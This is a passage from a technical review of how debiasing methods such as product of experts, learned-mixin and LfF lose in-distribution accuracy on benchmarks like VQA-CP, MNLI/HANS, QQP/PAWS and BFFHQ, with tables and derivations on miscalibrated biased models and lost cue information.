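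Earlier published figures for the same two methods show an even clearer split between question types. On VQA v2, yes/no accuracy was 81.2% with LM and 65.1% with LMH, while accuracy on "other" questions was only 0.5 points lower with LMH.

The formula for the main model's odds suggests why. The penalty raises g, and a high g turns a slight imbalance between answers into a strong reversal. If 60% of the answers to a question type are "yes", the main model gives "yes" a probability of 50% at g = 1 but only 23% at g = 4. For the question "What color is the door?", Clark and colleagues report a g of 0.87 without the penalty and 4.32 with it.

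The same pressure helps on the number questions in VQA-CP v2. According to Clark and colleagues, "2" is a common answer to "how many" questions in the training set but rare in the test set. Pushing the model away from "2" therefore helps on this test even if the model doesn't count any better. For a picture of 17 birds, the penalty raised g from 0.17 to 1.95.

LM loses almost no accuracy on VQA v2, where the question type is often a weak predictor of the answer. Without the penalty, LM can set g close to zero in such cases and return to ordinary training. The LM model that scored 49.1% on VQA-CP v2 was trained on different data, so the VQA v2 result doesn't show that LM improves accuracy on VQA-CP v2 without losing in-distribution accuracy.

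### Why a reversed distribution scores well on VQA-CP

A model can raise its score on VQA-CP v2 by reversing the training answer distribution, because the test distribution for each question type is roughly the inverse of the training one. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" tends to be the usual answer in the test. Teney and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* with a method that uses neither the image nor the full question. It identifies the question type from the first few words, counts how often each answer occurs with that type in training, and samples answers in inverse proportion to those counts.

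They also held out 8,000 training questions from VQA-CP v2 so that the same model could be tested both ID and OOD. The table shows percent accuracy on yes/no questions. The last column is for models retrained on VQA v2, the usual substitute for an ID test.

| Method | VQA-CP held-out (ID) | VQA-CP test (OOD) | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 79.5 | 43.0 | 77.7 |
| Sample answers by training frequency | 70.1 | 25.9 | 65.6 |
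| Sample answers by inverse frequency | 55.4 | 83.3 | 64.1 |
| UpDn, always reject the top answer | 44.1 | 82.4 | 48.2 |
| UpDn with random-image penalty | 64.2 | 83.9 | 76.5 |

Inverse sampling scored 83.3% on the OOD test, well above the score of about 73% for LM and LMH. Rejecting the answer with the highest probability under a trained model worked almost as well. Both methods were far worse than the ordinary model on the held-out ID questions.

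The random-image penalty is closer to a real debiasing method. Teney and colleagues trained the model on extra copies of the questions paired with random images, and penalised it for giving the correct answer a high score on those copies. At the penalty strength that maximised overall OOD accuracy, yes/no accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 15 points. When they retrained the model on VQA v2, the drop was only 1.1 points.

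The difference arises because the paired images in VQA v2 make "yes" and "no" about equally likely, which leaves little skew in the training answers for a debiasing method to reverse. The VQA v2 losses in the comparison by Han and colleagues may therefore understate how much ID accuracy their VQA-CP models lost.

"Other" questions are a better guide to whether a model has improved, because they have so many possible answers that inverse sampling gets only 0.02% of them right. In VQA-CP v2, RUBi gained 25 points on yes/no questions but lost 1.3 on "other" questions, so it looks poor by this standard. GGD gained about four points on "other" questions, which Han and colleagues take as evidence that it does more than exploit the inverse answer distribution. Teney and colleagues likewise found that a weaker random-image penalty raised OOD accuracy on "other" questions by 2.0 points, though it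 lowered ID accuracy on them by 2.3. A model can thus learn more from the image and still have a reversed preference between "yes" and "no".

These problems persisted after the original criticism. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) again found that debiasing methods exploit the near-inverse answer distributions, and that nearly all of them select models on the test set. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) still describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for bias in VQA.

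### Duplicates in QQP

Paraphrase detection provides more direct evidence, because Utama and colleagues test the same trained model on both QQP and PAWS and report accuracy for each label. High word overlap usually indicates a duplicate in QQP but not in PAWS. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
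|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 69.7 ± 4.3 | 51.7 ± 4.3 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 71.0 ± 2.3 | 49.9 ± 2.3 |

On QQP, learned-mixin lost 10.9 points of accuracy on duplicates and product of experts lost 7.6, while accuracy on non-duplicates changed by at most one point. A general shortage of training data would probably have lowered accuracy on both labels. Label under-fitting would produce this one-sided loss, because high-overlap duplicates lose most of their weight and the high-overlap pairs that keep their weight are non-duplicates.

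Debiasing also down-weights non-duplicates with low overlap, since the biased model classifies them correctly. Accuracy on these pairs may have held up because questions about different subjects are easy to tell apart.

The results on PAWS show the same change in preference. Both methods gained about 40 points on non-duplicates and lost more than 25 on duplicates. The average of the two accuracies rose from 53% to about 61%, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. This gain doesn't prove that the models understand word order better, because ordinary BERT calls almost every PAWS pair a duplicate, and raising its threshold for that answer might also improve the average. Utama and colleagues did not test this.

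To test whether the problem disappears when the training data include counterexamples to the overlap rule, they added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to QQP and tested on 10,000 others. Ordinary BERT became more accurate on non-duplicates and slowly lost accuracy on duplicates. Both changes were larger with product of experts, which reached 93% accuracy on non-duplicates while its accuracy on duplicates fell by up to 40%. The weights can explain this, because the biased model mislabels an added non-duplicate, which keeps nearly all of its weight, but correctly labels an added duplicate, which loses most of its weight.

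## Errors in the biased model that sets the weights

A perfect biased model would give each label the probability that the bias feature implies, and would not use the core feature. In practice, a biased model can be overconfident or underconfident, learn part of the intended task, or learn only part of the bias. These errors change the training weights, which can lower accuracy compared with using a perfect biased model.

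### How overconfidence reverses an answer

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, analysed what miscalibration does to an ideal main model, one that minimises its training loss exactly. They assume two equally common labels and, like Clark and colleagues, independence of the bias and core features given the label. Product of experts then makes the main model's probability for each label proportional to

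(probability of the label given the whole input) / (biased model's probability of the label)

Their theorem about in-distribution (ID) accuracy compares the main model with the best possible ID predictor, which uses both features. The main model's answer differs from this predictor's if and only if the biased model assigns the predictor's answer a higher probability than the predictor does. With two labels, 1 − b weighting gives the same condition.

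In the earlier example of yes/no questions, the bias feature alone made "yes" 90% likely. The table adds a core feature that favours one answer by 2 to 1.

| Core feature favours | Correct probability of "yes" from both features | Biased model's probability of "yes" | Main model's answer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 95% | 90% (calibrated) | "Yes" | None |
| "Yes" | 95% | 97% (overconfident) | "No" | ID and OOD |
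| "No" | 82% | 90% (calibrated) | "No" | ID only |
| "No" | 82% | 60% (underconfident) | "Yes" | OOD only |

Overconfidence in the biased model does the most harm, because it reverses the main model's answer even when the core feature and the bias feature both support it. Underconfidence leaves part of the bias in the main model, which protects ID accuracy but lowers out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Even a calibrated biased model lowers ID accuracy when a weak core feature contradicts the bias feature, because the main model then no longer predicts the answer the bias feature supports, which is usually correct in such cases.

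The other theorem relates the biased model's calibration error to how often the main model gives the answer that the core feature supports. Among samples to which the biased model assigns the same probability, the calibration error is the gap between that probability and the label's actual frequency. Once the error exceeds a threshold, the main model gives the supported answer less often as the error grows.

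The threshold is higher when the core feature is clearer. If the core feature always favoured one label by at least 19 to 1, the biased model in the example would have to assign "yes" a probability above 99.4% to reverse a correct "yes". Xiong and colleagues therefore expected calibration to matter most in language tasks, where people often disagree about the right label.

### Recalibrating the biased model

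To test this, Xiong and colleagues recalibrated several biased models before using them to debias BERT. Temperature scaling divides the biased model's logits by a constant T, which changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. Dirichlet calibration applies a learned linear transformation to the log-probabilities and can also change the labels. The table shows their product-of-experts results on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The shallow BERT is a copy of the main model trained on only 2,000 examples. The OOD test set is HANS for the word-overlap model and the shallow BERT, and the mismatched-genre version of MNLI-hard for the hypothesis-only model.

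| Biased model | Calibration | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | None | 82.8 ± 0.4% | 68.1 ± 3.4% |
| Word overlap | Temperature | 83.9 ± 0.3% | 69.1 ± 2.8% |
| Word overlap | Dirichlet | 84.1 ± 0.3% | 70.7 ± 1.5% |
| Shallow BERT | None | 80.7 ± 0.2% | 69.0 ± 2.4% |
| Shallow BERT | Temperature | 82.1 ± 0.2% | 69.9 ± 1.6% |
| Shallow BERT | Dirichlet | 82.3 ± 0.3% | 70.7 ± 1.0% |
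| Hypothesis only | None | 83.2 ± 0.2% | 79.4 ± 0.4% |
| Hypothesis only | Temperature | 82.9 ± 0.3% | 79.6 ± 0.4% |
| Hypothesis only | Dirichlet | 82.7 ± 0.4% | 79.4 ± 0.2% |

With ordinary training, the model scored 84.2% on the ID test, 61.2% on HANS and 76.8% on this version of MNLI-hard. Temperature scaling recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points of ID accuracy lost to debiasing with the word-overlap model, and 1.4 of the 3.5 points lost with the shallow BERT. Both of these biased models were overconfident. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered ID accuracy slightly, as the theorem predicts. ID accuracy changed in the same directions with DRiFt and with a method that weights each sample by 1/b.

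The OOD gains are less certain, since most are within the noise. Dirichlet calibration also raised the word-overlap model's accuracy on the training data from 54.8% to 69.9%, so its effect with that model may not come from calibration alone. For the shallow BERT, Xiong and colleagues used HANS results to choose which epoch of the calibrated runs to report, which could favour those runs.

They also varied T from 0.7 to 1.5 by hand and found that ID accuracy rose as the biased model became less confident. This fits the theorem, but a higher temperature also brings the loss closer to ordinary training, as Utama and colleagues' annealing does. A rise in ID accuracy is therefore evidence of better calibration only if OOD accuracy does not fall.

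On FEVER, Dirichlet calibration appears to remove the ID loss. Product of experts lowered development set accuracy from 87.1% to 84.0%, and calibration brought it back to 87.1% while raising accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 62.0% to 65.9%. But temperature scaling lowered development accuracy further, to 82.0%. Xiong and colleagues point out that label frequencies in this development set differ from those in the training set, so it is not strictly an ID test. The same caution applies to other FEVER results on this split.

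Calibration made no consistent difference on photos from nine ImageNet classes, where the biased model detected texture. Product of experts scored 94.6% on the in-distribution test without calibration and 94.6% or 94.7% with it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a clearer core feature could explain this. But they report no figures for ordinary training on these photos, so product of experts may not have lost any accuracy for calibration to recover.

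### Biased models that learn the task

A biased model that sees the whole input can also use the core feature to classify samples correctly. Down-weighting those samples then removes training signal that the main model needs for the task. If the biased model matched the best possible predictor, the main model would have nothing left to learn, because dividing the correct label probabilities by the biased model's identical probabilities makes every label equally likely.

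Sanh and colleagues came close to this extreme when they varied the size of their biased model, which they call a weak learner. They fine-tuned BERT models with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters on MNLI and used each to debias a BERT with 110 million. As the weak learner grew, ID accuracy fell slightly at first and then more steeply, while accuracy on HANS rose up to a point. The table gives the figures for the smallest and largest weak learners, with the HANS average calculated from the two labels.

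| Weak learner | MNLI (ID) | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| 4.4 million parameters | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| 41.4 million parameters | 28% | 3% | 97% | 50% |

Sanh and colleagues write that stronger weak learners encourage out-of-distribution generalisation at the expense of in-distribution accuracy. With the largest weak learner, however, both accuracies collapsed. The main model almost never predicted "entailment" on HANS, and its average accuracy there was no better than chance.

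They attribute the ID loss to a shrinking training signal, since a larger weak learner is confident and correct on more samples. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because 28% accuracy is below chance, which suggests that the main model had probably learned to avoid the biased model's answers, as in the deletion baseline of He and colleagues. The weak learner was also trained on the same samples as the main model. A larger network can fit those labels more closely, which would make it overconfident on the samples it is used to weight.

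Debiasing with even a small weak learner can remove useful information. On SQuAD, where a model answers questions by selecting words from a passage, product of experts with the 4.4-million-parameter weak learner lowered the ID score from 88.7 to 83.1. The scores on two adversarial versions changed by at most one point, so the model gained little robustness. Sanh and colleagues avoided part of the ID drop by adding some ordinary cross-entropy to the training loss, which brought the ID score back up to 86.5 and raised both adversarial scores by about two points or more.

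Utama and colleagues limited their biased model by training it on little data instead of making it smaller. They looked for a shallow BERT that classified 60% to 70% of unseen training samples correctly but made more than 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9, so the model was overconfident by design. They argued that this helps to identify biased samples, but the calibration results above suggest that HANS accuracy doesn't depend on high confidence.

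To check what the shallow models had learned, Utama and colleagues trained ten of them and split MNLI's development set into samples that a simple cue-based classifier got right and samples it got wrong. They did this once for word overlap and once for cues in the hypothesis.

| Cue used for the split | Accuracy where the cue works | Accuracy where the cue fails |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
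| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The shallow models evidently relied on both cues, so they flag samples that can be classified correctly from either one. But a model that followed only the cue in question would get nearly every sample in the last column wrong, and the shallow models got about half of them right, so they also used other biases, the core feature, or both.

Flagging more samples seems to lower in-distribution accuracy. Product of experts scored 2.2 points lower on MNLI with the shallow model than with a word-overlap model, with about the same accuracy on HANS. The word-overlap figure comes from another paper, but Utama and colleagues ran both versions themselves on QQP. There, the F1 score on duplicates was 87.9 with ordinary training, 84.3 with a word-overlap model and 77.4 with a shallow one.

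Some of this loss in ID accuracy seems to come from the biased model's overconfidence rather than from its learning the task. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the shallow BERT and the hypothesis-only model had similar accuracy on the training data (63.2% and 63.8%). Before calibration, the shallow model led to an ID accuracy 2.5 points lower than the hypothesis-only model did. After Dirichlet calibration, the difference was 0.4 points. Much of the shallow model's extra loss therefore seems to come from overconfidence, though the comparison is rough because the training schedules differed.

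### Conflicting samples as noise

A biased model can also learn too little of the bias. Implicit methods usually train it on the full dataset, including the few bias-conflicting samples. The bias predicts the wrong label for those samples, so the model can fit them only by learning the core feature or memorising them. Their loss under the biased model then falls, which lowers their weights in the main model's training.

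Lee and colleagues measured how far the biased model in Learning from Failure (LfF) falls short of being fully biased when 1% of training samples are conflicting. They used BFFHQ, a set of face photos with age as the label and gender as the bias feature, and Dogs & Cats, where the bias feature is the animal's colour. The OOD tests for both datasets contain only conflicting samples, so a fully biased model would score 0%.

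| Dataset | LfF's biased model, ID | LfF's biased model, OOD | With BiasEnsemble, ID | With BiasEnsemble, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 88.4% | 15.0% | 99.1% | 13.3% |
| BFFHQ | 99.5% | 55.8% | 98.9% | 38.0% |
| Dogs & Cats | 96.2% | 36.3% | 94.4% | 13.4% |

On BFFHQ, the supposedly biased model identified the age group correctly in more than half of the photos where gender pointed to the wrong one. To address this, Lee and colleagues' BiasEnsemble briefly trains five preliminary biased models and discards a sample if at least three of them give its correct label a probability below 0.99. The final biased model trains on the remaining samples, while the main model still trains on all the samples.

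They also tested the effect of conflicting samples directly by using the bias labels to remove those samples from the biased model's training data. The table shows the main model's OOD accuracy.

| Aligned samples kept | Conflicting samples kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

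Removing four fifths of the conflicting samples raised OOD accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Most of the gain disappeared when the aligned samples were also cut by four fifths, so the proportion of conflicting samples matters more than their number.

BiasEnsemble gave smaller but consistent gains without bias labels, such as an increase from 69.2% to 75.1% on BFFHQ. When 5% of BFFHQ's training samples conflicted with the bias, LfF alone scored 79.8% on the OOD test, below the 82.9% of ordinary training, but LfF with BiasEnsemble scored 85.5%.

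Lee and colleagues scored the main model only on OOD tests, and their ID figures are for the biased model, so these results don't show what happens to the main model's ID accuracy. A more strongly biased model may well lower the main model's ID accuracy further, since it gives aligned samples even less weight.

In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by training the biased model only on synthetic images. They train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the biased dataset and use it to generate 1,000 images per class. Because the generator reproduces the dominant pattern, nearly all of these images should be bias-aligned. The trained biased model then scores the real training images. One version of the method uses these scores in LfF's weight formula, and the other uses the biased model's errors to divide the training data into groups for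 Group DRO.

The version with LfF's formula scored 70.9% on BFFHQ's conflicting images, compared with 63.0% for LfF itself. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.6%, compared with 78.0% for LfF. The biased model also had a different, pre-trained architecture, so the synthetic images may not account for the whole improvement.

These benchmarks measure OOD or worst-group accuracy. Ciranni and colleagues report only one ID test, on CIFAR-10, where the Group DRO version scored 84.2% and ordinary training scored 83.3%. CIFAR-10 has no deliberate bias, so this result suggests that the method is harmless on such data, but it is not evidence that the method preserves accuracy on biased data.

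Their BFFHQ results allow a rough estimate of that. Half of the test images are aligned and half conflicting, so accuracy on the aligned half follows from the overall and conflicting figures:

| Version | Overall | Conflicting | Aligned (calculated) | ID accuracy at ρ = 0.995 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF weights | 83.2% | 70.9% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 74.7% | about 88% | about 88% |

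A model that used gender alone would score 99.5% on such an ID test. Keeping conflicting samples away from the biased model therefore does not remove the loss of ID accuracy, and the version with the higher accuracy on conflicting images loses more of it.

### What implicit and explicit methods miss

Implicit methods are more likely to down-weight samples that their biased model solved using the core feature. A small or shallow BERT sees both sentences of an MNLI pair, and only its limited size or training keeps it from comparing them properly. Its accuracy and confidence don't indicate whether it relied on a negation or on the meaning of the sentences. A hypothesis-only model of any size can't compare the two sentences, because it never sees the premise.

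Explicit methods have this protection but miss any bias that nobody listed. A word-overlap model does not detect the link between "nobody" in a hypothesis and contradiction, so the main model can keep using that cue. To check for such side effects, Utama and colleagues tested MNLI models on four other datasets for the same task. Debiasing against word overlap alone raised accuracy on two of them by more than a point and lowered it on the other two by about half a point. Debiasing with a shallow model raised accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. They used confidence regularization for this test. They do not report how much results varied between runs, so the half-point losses may be noise.

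A small drop in in-distribution accuracy is not enough to show that an explicit method has a better biased model, because the main model may have kept its accuracy by relying on cues that the biased model could not detect.

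## Accuracy that came from the bias itself

Debiasing can lower in-distribution (ID) accuracy even with a perfect biased model and unlimited training data. On ID data the bias feature helps to predict the label, so a main model that ignores it has less information to use. The size of the drop in accuracy depends on how well the core feature predicts the label by itself.

### An example with two cues

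Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and every input contains a core cue and a bias cue. The core cue points to the correct label 85% of the time on any data. The bias cue does so 95% of the time in the training data, so ρ = 0.95. Given the label, the two cues' errors are independent.

When the cues disagree on ID data, the bias cue is right 77% of the time. The best ID predictor therefore always follows the bias cue.

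| Predictor | ID test, ρ = 0.95 | Bias cue uninformative, ρ = 0.5 | Bias cue always wrong, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ID predictor (follows the bias cue) | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Core cue only | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If the core cue were right 99% of the time, the best ID predictor would follow that cue instead, and ignoring the bias cue would cost nothing. In this setting, the ID cost of ignoring the bias cue is

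max(0, ρ − core accuracy)

All of the lost accuracy is on bias-aligned samples. The core-only predictor gets 85% of them right, compared with 100% for the best in-distribution predictor. So a debiased model can lose accuracy on aligned samples without having learned the task badly.

The formula also shows that this explanation fails for Greedy Gradient Ensemble on Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.999. A well-trained network classifies MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy, so the missing colour information could account for only about one of the 13 points the method lost.

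### The ideal result of product of experts

Product of experts aims at the core-only predictor, as a short derivation shows. If the bias and core features are independent given the label y, Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x) ∝ P(y) × P(core | y) × P(bias | y)

P(y | bias) ∝ P(y) × P(bias | y)

Dividing the first line by the second leaves

P(y | x) / P(y | bias) ∝ P(core | y) ∝ P(y | core) / P(y)

The ratio on the left is the ideal main model in the analysis by Xiong and colleagues if the biased model outputs exactly P(y | bias). When the labels are equally common, the ratio is P(y | core), the prediction from the core feature alone.

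In the example, when the cues disagree, the correct odds are about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the bias cue's label, while the biased model's odds for that label are 19 to 1. Dividing the correct odds by the biased model's odds gives the core cue's label a probability of 85%, the same as the core cue alone would give. The ideal main model therefore scores 85% on the ID test, ten points below the best ID predictor, and more data of the same kind would not raise its score.

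Independence is a strong assumption for text. He and colleagues point out that bias features in text often mix superficial cues with useful meaning. In MNLI, for example, the word "not" is a cue for contradiction but also changes what a sentence means. Deleting such words would destroy the sentence's meaning, so He and colleagues locate the bias in the relation between feature and label rather than in the feature itself.

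When the assumption fails, the division can remove too much. Suppose the full meaning of a sentence pair, including the negation, favours contradiction by 2 to 1, and the negation alone favours it by 9 to 1. If the meaning already contains everything the negation contributes, the correct core-only odds are 2 to 1. Product of experts still divides by 9, which leaves odds of 2 to 9, or a probability of only 18% for contradiction. This error, called bias over-estimation, lowers ID accuracy by more than losing the spurious information would.

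### Measuring the lost information

Real samples differ in how clear the core feature is, so the formula underestimates the cost of ignoring the bias cue. Suppose the core feature determines the label on 90% of samples and is useless on the other 10%. A core-only predictor scores 95%. If the bias cue is also right 95% of the time, the formula predicts no cost. But a predictor that uses the bias cue only on the unclear samples scores 99.5%, so ignoring the cue costs 4.5 points. Even a weak cue can therefore improve ID accuracy if it helps on samples where the core feature does not.

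The synthetic MNLI tests by Clark and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Besides the two cues described earlier, they tested a token that matched the correct label 80% of the time. They also trained the same architecture with tokens that carried no information about the label, which estimates how accurate the model can be without the cue. The table compares this reference with ordinary training and with learned-mixin plus the entropy penalty (LMH), both tested on ID data. The last two columns give differences between the other columns, in percentage points.

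| Cue | Ordinary training | Trained without the cue | LMH | Loss from the missing cue | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token names the correct label 80% of the time | 86.49% | 78.94% | 77.65% | 7.55 | 1.29 |
| Token names the correct label 3% of the time | 83.56% | 78.94% | 78.57% | 4.62 | 0.37 |
| Token whose reliability depends on a second token | 87.90% | 78.86% | 76.65% | 9.04 | 2.21 |

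The missing cue accounts for 80% to 93% of LMH's accuracy loss. For the token in the first row, the simple formula gives a loss of only about one point, because the token alone is 80% accurate and the model without it is 79% accurate. The actual loss was over seven points, probably because the token helped most on pairs that were hard for the model.

Product of experts scored 81.3% on the ID test with the same token, above the reference, so it must still have used the token. When the token became random, its accuracy fell to 76.3%, below the 78.9% of the model trained without the cue. A model can therefore show only a small ID loss even though it still relies on the bias and has learned the task less well.

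The reference is a limit only for one architecture and training set. On ordinary MNLI, the recurrent model in these tests scored 78.7% and BERT scored 84.2%. A main model that uses the core feature better depends less on the cue, which may be one reason BERT lost less accuracy than the weaker models in He and colleagues' experiments.

### Adding the biased model back

If debiasing lowers in-distribution accuracy by removing the bias, putting the bias back should restore that accuracy. Putting it back restored the MNLI accuracy of the product-of-experts model that Utama and colleagues had debiased against word overlap, but it also returned accuracy on HANS to its original poor level.

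Either lost information or a shortage of training data could explain the recovery, because the biased model can answer the easy samples whether the main model lacks the cue or has learned too little from those samples.

In the two-cue example, suppose poor training reduces the main model's accuracy from 85% to 80%. Adding the bias cue back gives 95% accuracy either way, because the combined predictor follows the stronger cue whenever the two disagree. Under-fitted labels would be similarly hard to detect, because adding the biased model back also restores the preference for common labels.

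The recovery was also expected because product of experts trains the combination of the two models to fit the ID data, and only using the main model alone at test time departs from that objective. If accuracy had not recovered, that would have suggested some other kind of damage, but the recovery doesn't distinguish between the main explanations.

A more informative test would make the cue random and compare the debiased model with one trained on data where the cue was always random. The cue carries no information in that test, so ignoring it cannot lower accuracy, and any remaining gap comes from weaker learning or from continued use of the cue. In Clark and colleagues' results for a token that was right 80% of the time in training, LMH scored 76.8% when the token became random, 2.2 points below the model trained with a random token.

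### Cues that help without adding information

Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the core features fully determine the label. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) list two known causes: core features that are too noisy, and removal methods that damage the core features. They add a third cause, which comes from how a model fills gaps in its training data.

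Their simplest example is a linear regression with two core features and a target of y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training sample has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Among all solutions that fit this sample, training picks the one with the smallest squared weights:

- Without s, the solution is 2z₁, which ignores z₂.
- With s, the solution is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

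The correct weight on z₂ is 2. If α lies between 0 and 4, the model with s is more accurate on samples where z₂ varies; otherwise it is less accurate. The spurious feature s contains no information beyond z₁ and z₂, but when α is in this range, including s brings the weight on z₂ closer to 2, even though z₂ did not vary in the training data. Enough training data would remove this advantage.

Khani and Liang tested the idea on three datasets with small training sets. In Double-MNIST, each image shows two digits side by side, which match 90% of the time, and the model must name the left one. The spurious feature is the label of the right digit, given as an extra input. In CelebA, the task is to detect lipstick and the spurious feature is earrings. In a set of Wikipedia comments, the task is to detect toxicity and the spurious features are identity terms such as "gay". The accuracies are averages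 over 50 runs.

| Model | Double-MNIST, all | Same digits | Different digits | CelebA | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the spurious feature | 92.7% | 96.6% | 53.4% | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| Without it | 92.1% | 94.8% | 64.1% | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| Without it, plus self-training | 92.7% | 96.2% | 56.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

On Double-MNIST, the gap between the first two models shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts. Lost information would not explain this change.

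In the self-training in the last row, the model with the spurious feature labels a large set of unlabelled samples, and the model without the feature learns from those labels. This recovered all of the lost accuracy on Double-MNIST and about half on the toxic comments. Khani and Liang consider part of the loss on comments inherent, because some comments are toxic only when they contain certain identity terms and some labels are biased.

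On Double-MNIST, self-training recovered accuracy only on matching pairs. Both models without the extra input still receive the right-hand digit, and self-training lowered accuracy by 7.4 points on pairs with different digits, so the model had probably learned to recognise the right-hand digit and use it as a cue. This matches the linear theory, in which self-training reconstructs the spurious feature from the other inputs.

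Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a CelebA model's inputs but kept earrings, its accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Such a substitution can keep the average drop in accuracy small, and here it was only 0.4 points.

### Removing a cue without reweighting

If down-weighting alone caused the loss of ID accuracy, the loss should disappear when every training sample keeps its full weight. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, because they remove the cue only after training. They rewrite each test input once for every possible value of the cue and average the model's predictions across these versions.

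Their target is the optimal shortcut-invariant predictor. A predictor is shortcut-invariant if its expected loss stays the same however the relation between cue and label changes, and the optimal one has the lowest loss among these. If the cue and the core content are independent given the label, it equals P(y | core). For two labels, the ordinary model's log-odds then split into two parts:

log-odds from the whole input = log-odds from the core + log [P(cue | y = 1) / P(cue | y = 0)]

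This is the logarithmic form of the division in product of experts. The cue shifts every prediction by an amount that depends only on the cue's value. Averaging with equal weights gives somewhat wrong probabilities but ranks the samples in the same order as the optimal invariant predictor.

Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. One was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, with a user's opinion of the solution as the cue. The other was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the cue. A rule based on the cue alone would be right 95% of the time in training. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model scores a random positive sample above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These models trained only on the answers, like ordinary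 classifiers.

| Model | Maths, ID | Maths, cue reversed | Biographies, ID | Biographies, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.964 | 0.077 | 0.992 | 0.378 |
| Fine-tuning on data without the correlation | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, cue averaged out at test time | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Training did not down-weight any samples, but averaging out the cue still lowered ID performance by 0.288 on maths and 0.047 on biographies. Biographies contain clear evidence of occupation, while these models judge maths solutions poorly without the user's opinion. Performance therefore falls more where the core feature is less useful to the model, as in the two-cue example.

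Lost information explains only part of the drop on maths. The models that trained on data without the correlation reached 0.786, well above 0.676. The ordinary models had apparently learned less about the solutions because the opinion already predicted most of the answers. A shortcut can weaken learning of the core feature in ordinary training too, though this becomes visible only when the shortcut is removed.

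### When it is worth ignoring the cue

Giving up ID accuracy makes sense if the relation between cue and label could change in any way. Suppose a set of features keeps its relation to the label while everything else about the distribution may change. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) generalizes an earlier result by proving that, under mild conditions, the best predictor from those features alone has the lowest worst-case loss of any predictor across all such distributions. In the two-cue example, the core-only predictor's accuracy never falls below 85%, while the best ID predictor's can fall to 0%.

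A user less concerned with the worst case might prefer to follow the bias cue. If the test data mixed in-distribution samples with samples whose cue was uninformative, following the cue would give higher accuracy whenever more than about 78% of the samples were in-distribution. The worst-case guarantee offers no advantage to someone who knows that the test data will resemble the training data.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a way between these choices, which is to use invariant predictions to harness spurious features. The two-cue example shows how this can work without test labels. If the core cue has accuracy q and the two cues agree on a share a of the test samples, the bias cue's accuracy there is

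(a + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With q = 0.85, if the main model and the bias cue agree on 81.5% of samples, the cue is still 95% accurate. If they agree on 50%, the cue is uninformative. A system could follow the cue in the first case and ignore it in the second. The calculation requires that the errors be independent and that q be known. A main model that still relies on the bias would agree with the cue too often, making the cue look more reliable than it is.

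### Should a debiased model keep its correct answers?

Utama and colleagues expect a debiased model to still classify unambiguous samples correctly, and they treat a sample as unambiguous if the ordinary model classified it correctly. In the two-cue example, this definition is too broad. The best ID predictor classifies 95% of samples correctly, but the core cue indicates the wrong label on 15% of those. A core-only predictor will misclassify that 15%, however well it has learned the task.

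Their standard is reasonable for samples where the model can detect the core feature and that feature determines the label. If the model loses correct answers on these samples, it has learned too little or reversed its bias. The standard is too strict for samples that people label inconsistently or that the main model could solve only by using the cue.

Clark and colleagues call the loss of in-distribution accuracy unsurprising, because the strategies their method removes help on in-distribution data. But they also say an ideal method would block the shortcut and still require the model to solve the same samples by other means.

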